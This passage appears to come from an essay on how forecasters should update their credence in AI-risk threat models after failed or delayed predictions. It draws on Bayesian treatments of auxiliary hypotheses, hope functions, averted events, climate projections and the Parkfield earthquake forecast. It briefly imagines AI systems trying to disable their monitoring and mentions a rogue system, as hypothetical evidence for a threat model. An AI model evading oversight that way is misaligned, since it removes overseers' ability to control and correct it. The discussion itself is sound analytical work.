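| Speculative claim, secure assumption | 30% | 95% | 2% | 93% |

The well-supported claim loses about an eighth of its credence. The speculative claim loses half when the auxiliary assumption is equally uncertain, and more than nine-tenths when the assumption is nearly certain. These losses differ because, in each case, the failure increases the doubt about both h and a by the same factor. With h at 90% and a at 60%, there was a 46% chance that the two were not both true, so the forecaster divides each doubt by 0.46. Her doubt about h rises from 10% to 22%, and her doubt about a rises from 40% to 87%. In the last case she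 divides by 0.715, so her doubt about a rises only from 5% to 7%, while her doubt about h rises from 70% to 98%.

In both cases with the shaky assumption, the odds on h shrink to 40% of what they were, so the evidence does not count less against a well-supported claim. Dorling warns that the scale from 0 to 1 creates a kind of psychological illusion here. If the chance that a claim is false triples, a credence of 95% drops to 85%, which looks mild, while a credence of 75% drops to 25%, which looks disastrous.

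The table also exposes an inconsistent defence. After the failure, h can be true only if a was false, so under these assumptions:

new P(h) = old P(h) × new P(not-a)

Suppose an advocate gave the power claim a 30% probability, and the project then fails to appear. He can't keep the power claim at 30% and also remain 93% sure that his assumptions about chips and computing power were right. If he is still 93% sure of the assumptions, only 7% of his original 30% is left, which is about 2%.

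The forecaster also should not give the same excuse as much weight the second time. Suppose he blames the failure on a chip shortage, then makes a new prediction for 2030 that also assumes enough chips. If he believes his explanation, he should not expect the new prediction to succeed unless something has changed. If he has good evidence that the shortage is over, a second failure will count against the power claim much more, because he will have less reason to blame the chips.

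### Predictions that were only probable

The calculations so far suppose that h and a together rule out the observation. Few threat models are so strict. Even with enough chips and steady progress, company A might miss the deadline through bad luck. The forecaster then keeps all four possibilities, and the probability of the failure if h is true is an average over the two ways h could be true:

P(e | h) = P(e | h and a) × P(a|h) + P(e | h and not-a) × P(not-a|h)

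She compares this with P(e | not-h), as in any other use of Bayes' rule.

In the running example, the forecaster's credence in the power claim was 50%. Suppose she gives the auxiliary assumptions a 60% chance of all being true. She thinks the project had a 10% chance of failing if the power claim and all the assumptions were true, a 90% chance if the power claim was true but an assumption was false, and an 80% chance if the power claim was false. The chance of failure given the power claim is then 0.1 × 0.6 + 0.9 × 0.4, or 42%. The likelihood ratio is 0.42/0.8, which lowers her credence in the power claim from 50% to 34%.

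Her credences in the other two central claims stay at 50% and 80%, so her credence in the whole threat model falls from 20% to 14%. In the earlier calculation, it fell to about 1% after the same missed project, because the advocate had given the project a 98% chance and so allowed almost no chance that an auxiliary assumption would fail.

Uncertainty about whether h and a would produce the predicted event matters most when the assumptions were secure. If the speculative claim h starts at 30%, the assumption a is at 95%, and together they made the event certain, its absence lowers h to 2%. If they gave the event only an 80% chance, h falls to about 9%. But the forecaster has to state the 80% beforehand, because an advocate who predicted the event with near certainty and later calls it likely is changing the forecast.

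### Several auxiliary assumptions

The prediction about company A relied on several auxiliary assumptions, and there can be a substantial chance that at least one is false even if each is probably true. For example, five independent assumptions with a credence of 90% each have only a 59% chance of all being true.

Suppose the list comes down to four assumptions, independent of each other and of the power claim. To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose also that the project was certain if all five claims were true, and that the failure shows only that at least one of them is false.

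| Claim | Before the failure | After the failure |
|---|---|---|
| AI systems become extremely powerful | 50% | 28% |
| They do so gradually | 90% | 86% |
| Ability keeps pace with computing power as expected | 80% | 71% |
| Nothing interrupts company A | 90% | 86% |
| The test is suitable and the judges are fair | 95% | 93% |

Each assumption still looks fairly sound on its own, but there is now a 56% chance that at least one was false. An advocate looking for a single false assumption may not find a convincing candidate, and a critic who checks the assumptions one at a time may wrongly conclude that none was false.

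If the forecaster investigates and finds that a war halted company A's work, her credence in the power claim returns to 50%, because the war explains the failure whether or not the claim is true. If she confirms that progress was gradual, that nothing interrupted the company, and that the test was fair, her credence falls to 17%, because the only auxiliary assumption that could still be false is the one about pace. Confirming an auxiliary assumption after a failed prediction lowers credence in the central claim, which gives the claim's advocates a motive to leave the question open.

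Assumptions are often linked. For example, a war could both interrupt company A's work and cut off its supply of chips. If two assumptions each have a credence of 90% and are always either both true or both false, the chance that both are true is 90%, but multiplying them as if they were independent gives 81%. A forecaster who ignores such links will usually underestimate the chance that all her assumptions are true, and so blame the central claim too little for the failed prediction.

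The assumption that the test is reliable deserves special care, because a poor test can miss a real effect. Dorling discusses two experiments, by Holt and by Clauser, on correlations that quantum theory predicted and a rival class of theories ruled out. Holt ran his first and found no such correlations. In Dorling's reconstruction, both men initially gave quantum theory a 45% chance of being true and Holt's apparatus an 80% chance of being reliable. After Holt's result, the probability they give quantum theory drops to 14%. Their trust in the apparatus also drops, to 69%, even though they had expected this result, because an insensitive apparatus would also have found nothing.

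Clauser then found the correlations. Even if he had trusted his own apparatus only 50%, confidence in quantum theory would have risen to 89% and trust in Holt's apparatus would have fallen to about 7%. The credences are Dorling's guesses, but the same reasoning applies to tests of AI systems. If one team fails to get company A's system to complete a month-long project and another team succeeds, the success is much stronger evidence than the failure about what the system can do, provided that the second team has ruled out cheating and luck.

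### Whether Strevens simplifies too much

Branden Fitelson and Andrew Waterman objected in 2005 that Strevens's simplification is far stronger than it looks and oversimplifies the problem. Strevens replied that they had misdescribed the conditions under which he meant his treatment to apply.

When h and a together rule out the observation, Strevens's formula is exact only if the observation was as probable with h true and a false as it was with h false. In the calculation for Prout, the observation was twice as probable with h true and a false, so the full calculation gives h a posterior probability of 88%, while Strevens's formula gives 78%.

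For threat models, the error will often run the other way, because an auxiliary assumption can be false without making the failure likely. Gershman's consistency assumption rules this out: if h is true and a is false, whatever is true in place of a made the observation close to certain. Suppose that a chip shortage at company A would give the project only a 50% chance of failing, whereas failure was certain if the power claim was false. If the power claim starts at 30% and the assumption that the company had enough chips starts at 60%, Strevens's formula lowers the claim to 15%, and the full calculation lowers it to 8%. The claim stays as high as 15% only if a shortage would be severe enough to make failure certain.

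A forecaster who has reason to think that the observation fits one side better should therefore use the full calculation, as Dorling did. *The Quine-Duhem Thesis* (2024) compares the two approaches and also favours Dorling's. Strevens's formula is still useful when the forecaster has no such reason, or when she wants to know how much a defence of h depends on likelihoods that its defenders supplied.

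### Mayo's demand for separate tests

Deborah Mayo rejects the whole approach in *Duhem's Problem, the Bayesian Way, and Error Statistics* (1997). She compares it to a homework problem in which the scientists' verdict is given and the task is to find degrees of belief that would justify it. Swapping the roles of Newton's theory and the assumption about friction in Dorling's figures would put the blame on Newton's theory. The mathematics would be just as correct, so it cannot show which claim deserves the blame.

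She says scientists do not accept an excuse for a failed prediction without positive evidence for it. They test the auxiliary assumption separately, with methods that would probably expose a mistake if there were one. The result need not depend on how much anyone believes the main theory. She calls this approach error statistics because it uses probability to measure how reliable a test is, rather than to measure belief. *Corroboration and auxiliary hypotheses* (Rowbottom 2010) defends another non-Bayesian method, in Popper's tradition, on which scientists can judge auxiliary assumptions by how well corroborated they are.

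Mayo is right that a calculation can't replace evidence, but her demand is compatible with Bayes' rule. In the example with four assumptions, the credence in the power claim depended mostly on the separate checks, which could raise it back to 50% or lower it to 17%. Bayes' rule determined how much each finding should change it.

A forecaster cannot always test each assumption separately. She can check whether company A received its chips, but she may never be able to test whether ability would have kept pace with computing power if the company had spent twice as much. A government may also have to act before the tests are finished. In both cases, someone must decide how much to believe the untested assumptions, and Mayo's method of testing auxiliary assumptions does not assign them probabilities.

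### How far the starting credences matter

Even someone who accepts Bayes' rule may object that the starting credences are subjective. Mayo points out that giving Newton's theory 90% leaves only 10% for every alternative, including those nobody has thought of yet, and she cites the philosopher Abner Shimony's advice to leave them much more. She also doubts that anyone can say how strongly a scientist would have expected an observation before it was made. Critical Rationalism's *The Duhem Problem* (2018) notes that a prior credence has to exclude the evidence even when the evidence is already known.

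Forecasters can avoid that last difficulty more easily than historians can. Dorling had to guess what astronomers would have bet more than a century earlier, but a forecaster can write down her credences in 2026 for a prediction that comes due in 2028, and critics can then hold her to them.

The result still depends heavily on the numbers chosen. This table gives the credence in h after a failure, calculated with Strevens's formula from several starting points.

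| Credence in h before | If a was at 30% | If a was at 60% | If a was at 95% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 7% | 4% | 0.6% |
| 30% | 23% | 15% | 2% |
| 50% | 41% | 29% | 5% |
| 90% | 86% | 78% | 31% |

Suppose a sceptic starts at 10%, an advocate starts at 90%, and both gave the auxiliary assumption 60%. After one failure, the sceptic ends at 4% and the advocate at 78%. They still disagree about the threat, but they can agree that the failure cut the odds on h to 40% of what they were, whatever those odds had been. A forecaster should therefore publish this factor as well as her final credence, so that readers can apply it to their own starting odds.

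The factor depends heavily on how secure the auxiliary assumption was. In the table, someone who starts at 30% can end up anywhere from 23% to 2%. People can often investigate this part of the dispute. The sceptic and the advocate may never agree on the prior probability that AI systems become extremely powerful, but they can look up how many chips company A received.

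## When the predicted event does not arrive on time

A missed deadline is one observation, but a forecaster waiting for an event makes a new one every year it doesn't happen. How much each of those years should lower her credence depends on when her threat model implied the event would probably happen. A year without it matters a great deal if she expected it next year, but hardly at all if she expected it some time this century.

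### What a wait costs

Suppose that a forecaster compares two hypotheses. On one, the event will come eventually, and she can give a probability for its arrival by any date. On the other, it will never come. Write p for her credence that it will come, and F(t) for the probability that it arrives by time t if it is coming at all. If t passes without the event, Bayes' rule gives:

new p = p(1 − F(t)) / [p(1 − F(t)) + 1 − p]

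If the event is coming, the chance that it has not arrived by time t is 1 − F(t), where F(t) is the chance that it arrives by then. If it is never coming, the chance that it has not arrived is 1. The likelihood ratio is therefore 1 − F(t), and the forecaster multiplies her old odds that the event is coming by this ratio.

In the running example, the forecaster's credence in the power claim was 50%. Suppose she also thinks that, if the claim is true, the first extremely powerful AI system has a 50% chance of appearing by the end of 2035 and a 90% chance by the end of 2050. Her credence in the power claim then falls to 33% if 2035 ends without such a system, and to 9% if 2050 does. If her credences in the goals and oversight claims stay the same, her credence in the whole threat model falls from 20% to 13% at the end of 2035 and to 4% at the end of 2050.

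Passing a median date is no disgrace, since about half of a good forecaster's events should arrive after their medians. The rest of the distribution matters just as much. Suppose two forecasters each give a threat model a 50% chance of being right and expect the predicted event only if it is. Both put the median date at 2035, but one puts the 90% point at 2038, while the other spreads the remaining probability over many decades. If the event has not happened by the end of 2035, both should lower their probability that the model is right to 1/3. If it still has not happened three years later, the first should be at 9%, while the second should have barely moved from 1/3. A forecaster who publishes only a median has not told readers how to judge a delay.

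Forecasters who start out very confident should still lose confidence as time passes without the event, but most of the drop comes late. A commenter on the blog Astral Codex Ten gives the example of being 99% sure that something will happen within 1,000 days, with every day equally likely. That confidence barely changes after one day without the event, but it falls to about 50% after 990 days.

### The hope function

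The chance that an event will come at all can fall while the chance that it will come next year rises. *The Ups and Downs of the Hope Function In a Fruitless Search* (Falk, Lipson and Konold, 1994) illustrates this with a lost letter. There is an 80% chance the letter is in a desk with eight drawers, and it is equally likely to be in any drawer. Each empty drawer makes it less likely that the letter is in the desk, but more likely that it is in the next drawer. The paper's "hope functions" trace these two probabilities as the search goes on.

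The same arithmetic applies to a forecast spread over years. Suppose a forecaster gives an 80% chance that the first extremely powerful AI system will appear in the ten years from 2027 to 2036, spread evenly at 8% a year, and a 20% chance that it will appear later or never. The table also gives the hazard rate, which is the chance that the event happens in the next year given that it has not happened yet. This rate is calculated on the assumption that the event will happen within the ten years.

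| Empty years so far | Chance it comes in the remaining years | Hazard rate if it is coming in the decade | Chance it comes next year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80% | 10% | 8% |
| 5 | 67% | 20% | 13% |
| 8 | 44% | 50% | 22% |
| 9 | 29% | 100% | 29% |

Five years without the event rule out 40 of the original 80 percentage points. That leaves 60 points, 40 for the remaining five years and 20 for a later arrival or none, so the chance that the event arrives in those five years is 40/60, or 67%. Each of the five years gets about 13%. In general, if a forecast spreads a total probability L equally over n years and i years pass without the event, the chance that it arrives in the remaining years is L(n − i)/(n − iL), and the chance that it arrives in the next year is L/(n − iL).

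People find this hard. Falk and colleagues gave 61 students in Massachusetts the letter problem or a similar one about a late-night bus. Only 12 said that the long-term chance falls and the short-term chance rises, and none of the students asked for numbers got all three right. Many students kept one of the two probabilities fixed. Some insisted that the letter had an 80% chance of being in the desk however many drawers were empty. Others kept the chance for each drawer at 10%, so they subtracted 10 percentage points from the total for each empty drawer.

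People make the same two mistakes when they argue about forecasts. After five years without the event, an advocate who keeps the total probability at 80% is too confident. A critic who subtracts 8 points for each of those years gets 40%, which is too low.

Making the 20% visible helped. When the researchers described a desk with ten drawers, two of them locked, a third of a new group of 54 students solved the problem. None of them then solved the bus problem, although it has the same structure. A forecaster might likewise do better by writing down the probability that the event never comes next to the probabilities for each year.

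The chance that the event arrives next year is the credence that it is coming multiplied by the hazard rate, so it rises only if the hazard rate grows fast enough to outweigh the falling credence. Falk and colleagues contrast the desk with a bus company whose buses arrive at random, so that a long wait does not mean the next bus will come any sooner. Suppose the event has an 80% chance of being on its way and, if so, a constant 10% chance of arriving each year. After five years without the event, the chance that it is coming has fallen to 70%, and the chance for next year has fallen from 8% to 7%. An advocate who calls the event "overdue" is assuming a rising hazard rate and should explain why it rises.

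### Repeated warnings

A cautious person often has to warn about a danger many times before it arrives, if it ever does. In *Against The Generalized Anti-Caution Argument*, published on Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander argues that these early warnings are not failed predictions. He imagines a patient who wants to try an experimental drug. The doctor says nobody knows whether 100 mg is safe, but the patient takes it and is fine. The same happens at 250 mg and 500 mg. The patient then decides the doctor is a fraud, takes 1,000 mg, and dies.

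The doctor never predicted that any particular dose would kill. Alexander makes the same point with numbers, using the fear that Western weapons deliveries to Ukraine would provoke Russia into using a nuclear weapon. Suppose that under one theory each new type of weapon has a 2% chance of provoking a nuclear strike, and under a rival theory it has no chance. Someone who starts with even odds and sees three deliveries without a strike should multiply the odds on the first theory by 0.98 three times. That lowers their credence in it only from 50% to 48.5%.

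Alexander limits the argument to risks that rise towards a threshold, such as poisoning as a drug dose increases or death as an old man ages. He contrasts these with the claim of an invented pundit, Penny Panic, who says before each election that the Republicans will cancel elections and rule as dictators. There is no reason to think this becomes more likely each time, so listeners should start with a fixed chance per term and change it only if they get new evidence. If Penny gives a high probability and nothing happens, they should quickly stop trusting her. Someone who starts at 45%, halfway between Penny's 90% and their own near-zero estimate, should be down to 0.09% after three uneventful terms.

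The doctor's warnings, like the earlier one about the power grid, had low probabilities, so a few quiet trials would count little against her whether or not the risk was rising. Separately, she knows that a toxic dose exists, so she can still expect higher doses to be more dangerous. A forecaster who gave similarly low probabilities may have no such knowledge, and then she should lower her credence slowly but steadily. At 2% a trial, 35 quiet trials halve the odds that she is right.

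If a theory predicts a rising risk, later failed predictions also count more against it. Suppose an advocate says that the chance of disaster is 2% at the first step, then 5%, 20% and 50%, while the rival theory says it is always zero. If all four steps pass without a disaster, a forecaster who started with 50% credence in the advocate's theory should end at 27%, with most of the drop coming from the last step. An advocate who claims that the danger is growing should therefore say how large it has become, since repeating 2% at every step describes a constant risk.

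Readers of the essay raised a more basic objection. One commenter on Astral Codex Ten said that in disputed cases, such as Ukraine, the principle assumes the point at issue. Another thought that Russia's threats had lost force each time it failed to carry them out, so a later delivery was safer than an early one would have been. That would mean the hazard rate was falling.

The objection fails for the drug, because toxicology gives good reason to believe that the drug has a lethal dose even before anyone tests it. The objection is harder to answer for AI. Alexander includes AI among his examples because he thinks it must become powerful at some level of technological progress, which is close to the power claim. But a threat model about AI systems that pursue dangerous goals also needs the goals and oversight claims, and people's defences may improve as the systems do. One of his readers suggested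 that enough trustworthy AI systems could stop a rogue system trained with ten times as much computing power. Another doubted that the weaker systems would be trustworthy or would cooperate, and thought that the gap in ability might be larger than the one between humans and monkeys. They disagree about whether danger rises with ability, which counting past warnings can't settle. Alexander's case is stronger for harms that people cause by misusing AI, because it doesn't depend on the systems' own goals.

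Forecasters also usually have evidence besides the event's failure to arrive. Another commenter pointed out that an old person in average health is less likely to die this year than the actuarial table implies, because many deaths follow months of visible illness. Similarly, a threat model may imply warning signs well before the harm. If AI systems were expected to handle longer and longer tasks before becoming extremely powerful, five years with no increase in task length would be stronger evidence against extremely powerful AI than its absence alone. If task length had increased steadily over that time, forecasters could become more confident that such AI will arrive, even though it hadn't yet.

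### Endless postponement

A forecaster still can't keep her credence unchanged by moving the date whenever the old one passes, but a later date is not in itself a sign of bad faith. In the example with ten equally likely years, the forecaster's median date, if the event is coming in the decade, is the end of 2031. After five years without the event, it is the middle of 2034. With a constant hazard rate of 10% a year, the median is always about seven years away. A forecaster who keeps saying "about seven years" can be consistent, as long as her credence that the event is coming at all keeps falling.

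A forecaster can divide her credence among several schedules to work out how much a missed date should lower her confidence in the timing, and how much in the event happening at all. Suppose she gives 40% to a fast schedule, on which the event is equally likely in each year from 2027 to 2036. She gives 40% to a slow schedule, on which it is equally likely in each year from 2027 to 2066, and 20% to the event never happening.

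| No event by the end of | Fast schedule | Slow schedule | Never |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 40% | 40% | 20% |
| 2031 | 27% | 47% | 27% |
| 2036 | 0% | 60% | 40% |
| 2046 | 0% | 50% | 50% |
| 2056 | 0% | 33% | 67% |
| 2066 | 0% | 0% | 100% |

A first decade without the event rules out the fast schedule but only lowers the chance that the event ever comes from 80% to 60%. So in 2036 she can honestly say that she was mostly wrong about the date. She also has to change her forecast for the next decade. In 2026 she gave the event a 50% chance of arriving within ten years, but in 2036 the same credences imply only a 20% chance for the next ten. If she announces another 50%, she is adding a schedule that was not in her original forecast, and she needs new evidence for it.

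Even a forecaster who is certain that the event will eventually happen has to update on the delay. The online edition of the chapter by Falk and colleagues includes a footnote in which Muehlhauser and Salamon imagine nature tossing a coin of unknown bias each year to decide whether AI arrives. By their count, 56 years had passed without AI since the 1956 Dartmouth conference. A wait that long would have a probability of only 0.3% if the annual chance were 10%, but would be unsurprising if it were 1% or less. A long delay is therefore strong evidence against a high annual chance, but does little to distinguish between low ones.

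To stop the dates from sliding forever, the forecaster has to settle several things before the wait begins:

- **The event.** She says what will count as an extremely powerful AI system and who will decide.
- **The chance that it never comes.** If she gives this 0%, no delay can ever count against her central claim.
- **The whole distribution.** She gives at least a median, a 90% point and whatever probability lies beyond it.
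- **The clock.** The event might depend on calendar years, on computing power or on the amount of training data, as a commenter on Astral Codex Ten noted. If she uses computing power, a year in which nobody builds larger systems uses up none of her probability. But she cannot switch clocks after a failure to whichever ran slowest.
- **The reasons for resetting the dates.** She might say that a war which halts chip production for two years will move every date back by two years.

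She can then publish a table like the one above, which commits her to a credence for each year in which nothing happens. If she later departs from it, critics can ask what she learned. (The later section on justified revisions considers when a forecaster may fairly say she was only "off on timing".)

### Averted events and void predictions

Sometimes somebody prevents the predicted event. Suppose that, under a threat model, an event had a 90% chance of happening by the end of 2028 if nobody intervened. The government halted the relevant training run in 2027, and the event did not happen. The forecaster had 50% credence in the threat model and thought the event was impossible if the model was false.

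Without the halt, her credence would fall to 9%. If the halt was certain to prevent the event, a quiet year was equally probable whether or not the threat model was right, and she stays at 50%. If she gives the halt a 70% chance of preventing an event that would otherwise have happened, the probability of a quiet year under the threat model was 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.7, or 73%, and her credence falls to 42%. Successful prevention can thus keep a failed prediction from counting against a threat model, but it adds no support, so an advocate is wrong to treat the quiet year as proof that his warning was right.

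The 70% needs evidence, because almost any failed forecaster can find some precaution that somebody took. The ozone layer is a good comparison. When sunlight breaks down chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), once common industrial chemicals, they release chlorine that destroys ozone. Governments restricted CFCs under a treaty called the Montreal Protocol. Newman, Oman and colleagues (2009), in *What would have happened to the ozone layer*, simulated a world without the restrictions. According to NASA's *A World Without The Montreal Protocol*, the simulated global ozone level was below 110 Dobson units by 2065, compared with about 275 for a healthy reading over Antarctica. Mongabay's *In saving the ozone layer we avoided even more intense global warming* (2021) describes a later study in which the ozone layer collapsed by 2040 in the worst case.

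The two dates differ by decades, and Richard Stolarski, who worked on the earlier simulation, told Live Science, for *Earth's Future*, that its quantities "may not be absolutely correct". He still thought the basic results were clear. A simulation alone cannot prove that prevention worked, because it may repeat mistakes in the original warning. The ozone case is convincing because scientists could check much of it separately. They knew how chlorine destroys ozone and had seen the layer thinning over Antarctica. After production of the chemicals mostly stopped, their abundance in the atmosphere began to decline slowly, as expected of substances that can stay there for fifty years or more.

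A forecaster who says that people averted an AI disaster should look for the same kind of evidence. She should be able to show that the danger was growing before the intervention, that the intervention was early enough and large enough to interrupt it, and, if possible, that harm occurred where nobody intervened. Near misses are especially useful. If inspectors had caught several AI systems trying to disable their monitoring, the goals claim would gain support even though no harm followed. She would have less reason to credit the inspectors with preventing a disaster if they had searched competently and found no such attempt.

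If the forecaster had made her prediction conditional on no intervention, the halt would make it void rather than false. She should therefore publish two probabilities, one for the event overall and one for the event if nobody intervenes. The overall probability tests her judgement of both the politics and the threat.

The forecaster can still learn from a void prediction, because the reason its condition failed may be evidence. In the first section, she predicted that company A's system would complete the month-long project if the company doubled its computing power in 2027. If the company did not double it because a factory burned down, she learns little about AI. If it held back because extra computing power had stopped improving its systems, the power claim loses support. A forecaster whose predictions are nearly all void has no record of success, even if her reasons are good.

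### Forecasts that only survivors can check

If a forecast of human extinction comes true, nobody will be left to record it. Cold Button Issues concludes in *Don't Be Comforted by Failed Apocalypses* that past failures of doomsday predictions should give people little comfort, since people could only ever observe failures. The argument draws on *Anthropic Shadow*, in which Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom (2010) claim that estimates based on historical frequencies systematically understate the risk of catastrophes that would leave no observers.

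Thomas (2024), in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, points out that their argument overlooks survival itself as evidence. Suppose that each period has a 50% chance of a supervolcanic eruption, and that people survive an eruption only 10% of the time. Any survivors will typically find eruptions in only about one in eleven past periods, so the true rate is 5.5 times the observed one. But people who see one eruption in eleven periods should not multiply by 5.5, because if eruptions were that common, they would probably not have survived so long. Thomas argues that this evidence cancels out the effect of survivors seeing fewer eruptions.

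A small calculation supports him. A record of eleven periods with one eruption, which people survived, is about 72 times as probable if the chance of an eruption in each period is 1 in 11 as if it is 1 in 2. The 10% chance of surviving the eruption multiplies both probabilities, so it doesn't affect the comparison.

Defenders of the shadow reply that a person can watch a coin land either way but can never observe her own extinction. Thomas answers by imagining a Martian who studies the earth and would have existed whatever happened here. The Martian and a human have essentially the same evidence about eruptions, so they should reach the same estimate. Thomas admits that part of his argument is controversial, because it depends on how people should reason before they know who or where they are. But his opponents have to say that the human should ignore a fact that the Martian should use, and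 it is hard to see why.

The dispute matters little for most forecasts. If someone's model gives extinction a 2% chance each year, surviving a year multiplies the odds that the model is right by 0.98 on Thomas's view and leaves them unchanged on the opposing view. The dispute does matter if the model gave extinction a 90% chance by 2030, because on Thomas's view reaching 2031 cuts those odds to a tenth of what they were. The opposing argument does not apply to predictions that would leave witnesses if they came true, such as what company A's system will do in 2028.

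### Why a lower credence may still justify precaution

A government does not need to believe that a disaster is likely before it acts. A precaution is worth its cost, in expected terms, if

credence in the harm × fraction of the risk removed × size of the loss > cost of the precaution

Suppose the harm would cost 1,000 units and a precaution would cut the risk by a quarter. The table compares a precaution that costs 10 units with one that costs 40, using the forecaster's credences in the whole threat model from the start of this section.

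| | Credence | Expected loss avoided | Worth 10 units? | Worth 40 units? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In 2026 | 20% | 50 | Yes | Yes |
| No extremely powerful system by the end of 2035 | 13% | 33 | Yes | No |
| No extremely powerful system by the end of 2050 | 4% | 9 | No | No |

Once the median date has passed without the event, the expensive precaution is no longer justified, but the cheap one still is. This calculation treats the harm as equally bad whenever it comes. A measure that lasts only one year should instead be judged by the chance of harm in that year. As the hope function showed, that chance can rise the longer the event fails to happen, so the case for emergency measures may get stronger even while the long-term threat becomes less credible.

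Even a small risk to human lives can justify spending large sums. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, starts from American policymakers' valuation of a life at roughly $10 million. At that value, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, which is more than a year's economic output per head. If the estimated risk fell to 0.1%, the figure would still be $10,000. How much a government should spend depends on whether the spending reduces the risk, but at least 1% of GDP a year is justified in most of the scenarios Jones models.

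The exact credence matters more for precautions that delay AI, because they also delay its benefits. In slides on the same subject, Jones asks what one-time risk of killing everyone people should accept in exchange for much faster economic growth. If each doubling of consumption adds the same amount to well-being, the answer is 33%. If extra consumption loses its value faster than that, the answer drops to 2% or less, but it rises to about 25% if AI would also halve death rates from other causes. With a cutoff of 2%, a forecaster whose credence fell from 10% to 1% after a run of failed predictions should stop opposing development, but she could still support spending heavily on making AI safer.

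## How climate and earthquake forecasters found which part had failed

When a forecaster uses Bayes' rule to judge which part of a failed forecast was probably wrong, the answer depends on how much she trusted each part beforehand. Sometimes she can check the parts directly instead. If she recorded the forecast's inputs, she can replace them with the values that actually occurred, rerun the same calculation, and see whether the result matches the observations.

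Suppose an engineer predicts that a reservoir will rise by six metres over the winter, because she expects 300 mm of rain and thinks that every 50 mm raises the water by a metre. It rises by four. If the rain gauge shows 200 mm, her rain forecast was wrong but her rule about the reservoir was right. She should distrust the rule next winter only if the gauge shows 300 mm, because then the rain forecast was right and the rule was wrong.

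Climate scientists have used this kind of check to defend their central mechanism, but seismologists had to abandon theirs after applying the check to a famous earthquake forecast.

### Seventeen climate projections

Climate models calculate how much the earth warms in response to a forcing, which is a change in the balance between the energy arriving from the sun and the energy escaping to space. Carbon dioxide (CO2) from human activity is a large forcing, so anyone projecting temperatures decades ahead also had to guess how much CO2 the air would contain. According to RealClimate (2019), a website run by climate scientists, some assumed 450 parts per million in 2020, which would have made even a model with perfect physics project the wrong temperature.

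Hausfather, Drake and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating the Performance of Past Climate Model Projections*, compared 17 projections from 1970 to 2001 with the temperatures that followed. They looked first at warming over time, and then at warming per unit of forcing. For the second comparison they did not run the old models again. They took the temperatures and forcings from each publication and calculated:

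implied transient climate response = 3.7 × change in temperature / change in human-caused forcing

Researchers divided each projection's warming by its change in forcing, then multiplied by about 3.7 watts per square metre, the forcing produced by doubling the CO2 in the air. The result is the warming that would accompany a doubling. For example, if the temperature rose by 0.5°C while the forcing rose by 1 watt per square metre, the result would be 1.85°C. They calculated the same quantity from observations, and counted a projection as consistent if the 95% confidence interval for the difference between the projected and observed values included zero.

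Ten of the 17 projections were consistent with observed warming over time, while four showed too much warming and three too little. When the comparison used warming per unit of forcing, 14 were consistent, because five of the seven misses became matches and one match became a miss.

The best-known of the five is a projection that James Hansen and his colleagues published in 1988, which featured in testimony to the US Congress. The scenario they thought most plausible overestimated later warming by about 54%. Its forcing also grew 27% faster than the real forcing, mostly because they overestimated methane and halocarbons, a family of chemicals that includes CFCs. Dividing 1.54 by 1.27 gives 1.21, so the model warmed roughly 21% too much for the forcing it received. The wrong inputs therefore explain more than half of the overshoot, and the rest falls within the uncertainty.

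Critics were right that the 1988 projection overestimated warming. It projected about 54% more than occurred, and a legislator who relied on it would have planned for too much warming. But this error was a poor reason to think that the physics exaggerated warming by the same percentage.

### Errors that had cancelled out

The correction also exposed faults in projections that had looked good. Several models from the 1970s assumed that the atmosphere responds to a forcing immediately. This ignored the heat that the oceans slowly absorb, so the models projected too much warming for a given forcing. They also left out every forcing except CO2, which made the total forcing too low. The two errors roughly offset each other, so the projected temperatures were about right.

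A 1970 projection by Mitchell shows how much error such luck can hide. Hausfather and colleagues scored each projection on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and anything below 0 is worse than predicting no change. Mitchell's scored 0.91 on warming over time, the second-best result of the 17, but 0.41 on warming per unit of forcing. It was the one projection that matched observations on the first measure but not on the second.

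Across all 17 projections, the correction improved eight scores, worsened eight and left one unchanged. The average score was 0.69 on both measures, so the rise from 10 matches to 14 doesn't mean the projections were closer to reality on average. Uncertainty about past forcing also widens the margins, which makes it easier for some projections to count as matches. For example, the score of one projection by Manabe fell from 0.84 to 0.51, but it remained a match. Wider margins can't fully explain the increase in matches, though, because all five projections that became matches also improved their scores.

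The stronger evidence for the physics is that Hausfather and colleagues found no sign that the models had systematically overestimated or underestimated warming.

### The Parkfield forecast

Parkfield lies on the San Andreas fault in central California. Earthquakes of about magnitude 6 struck there in 1857, 1881, 1901, 1922, 1934 and 1966, an average of 22 years apart. In *The Parkfield, California, Earthquake Prediction Experiment*, Bakun and Lindh (1985) predicted that the next one would come before 1993.

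In Bakun and Lindh's model, the two sides of the fault slide past each other steadily at depth, while a shallower patch stays stuck. Strain builds up on the patch until it reaches its breaking point and slips. They assumed that the fault accumulated 2.8 cm of unreleased slip a year and that each earthquake released 60 cm, which gives an earthquake about every 21 years.

The 1934 earthquake did not fit the pattern, because it came only 12 years after the one before and 32 years before the next. Bakun and Lindh suggested that a foreshock had set it off early, and they left it out when they fitted a line to the dates. The line gave a predicted date of January 1988, with a 95% confidence interval of plus or minus 5.2 years. Their model allowed for an occasional early earthquake but not a late one.

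According to *Earthquake prediction lessons from Parkfield Experiment*, the Parkfield prediction was the first earthquake prediction that the National Earthquake Prediction Evaluation Council approved. It also helped persuade officials to choose Parkfield for a major monitoring study. The earthquake had not happened by 1993. It struck on 28 September 2004. The table draws on the California Integrated Seismic Network's *Comparison with the forecast* and Harris and Arrowsmith (2006), *Introduction to the Special Issue on the 2004 Parkfield Earthquake*.

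| What seismologists expected or hoped for | What happened in 2004 |
|---|---|
| An earthquake of about magnitude 6 | Magnitude 6.0 |
| A rupture along the same section of the fault | The same section |
| A date before 1993 | More than eleven years late |
| A rupture running from northwest to southeast | The rupture ran the other way |
| A magnitude 5 foreshock 17 minutes earlier, as in 1934 and 1966 | No foreshock |
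| Measurable warning signs | Instruments recorded nothing unusual |

### What the measurements ruled out

Researchers used decades of ground surveys around Parkfield to estimate how far the fault slipped in 1966 and how quickly strain had built up since. Harris and Arrowsmith report that, in each of these calculations, the fault had built up enough strain to repeat the 1966 slip long before 2004. These results count against one possible defense of regular recurrence, that the fault was not yet ready to break because strain had built up more slowly after 1966 than Bakun and Lindh assumed.

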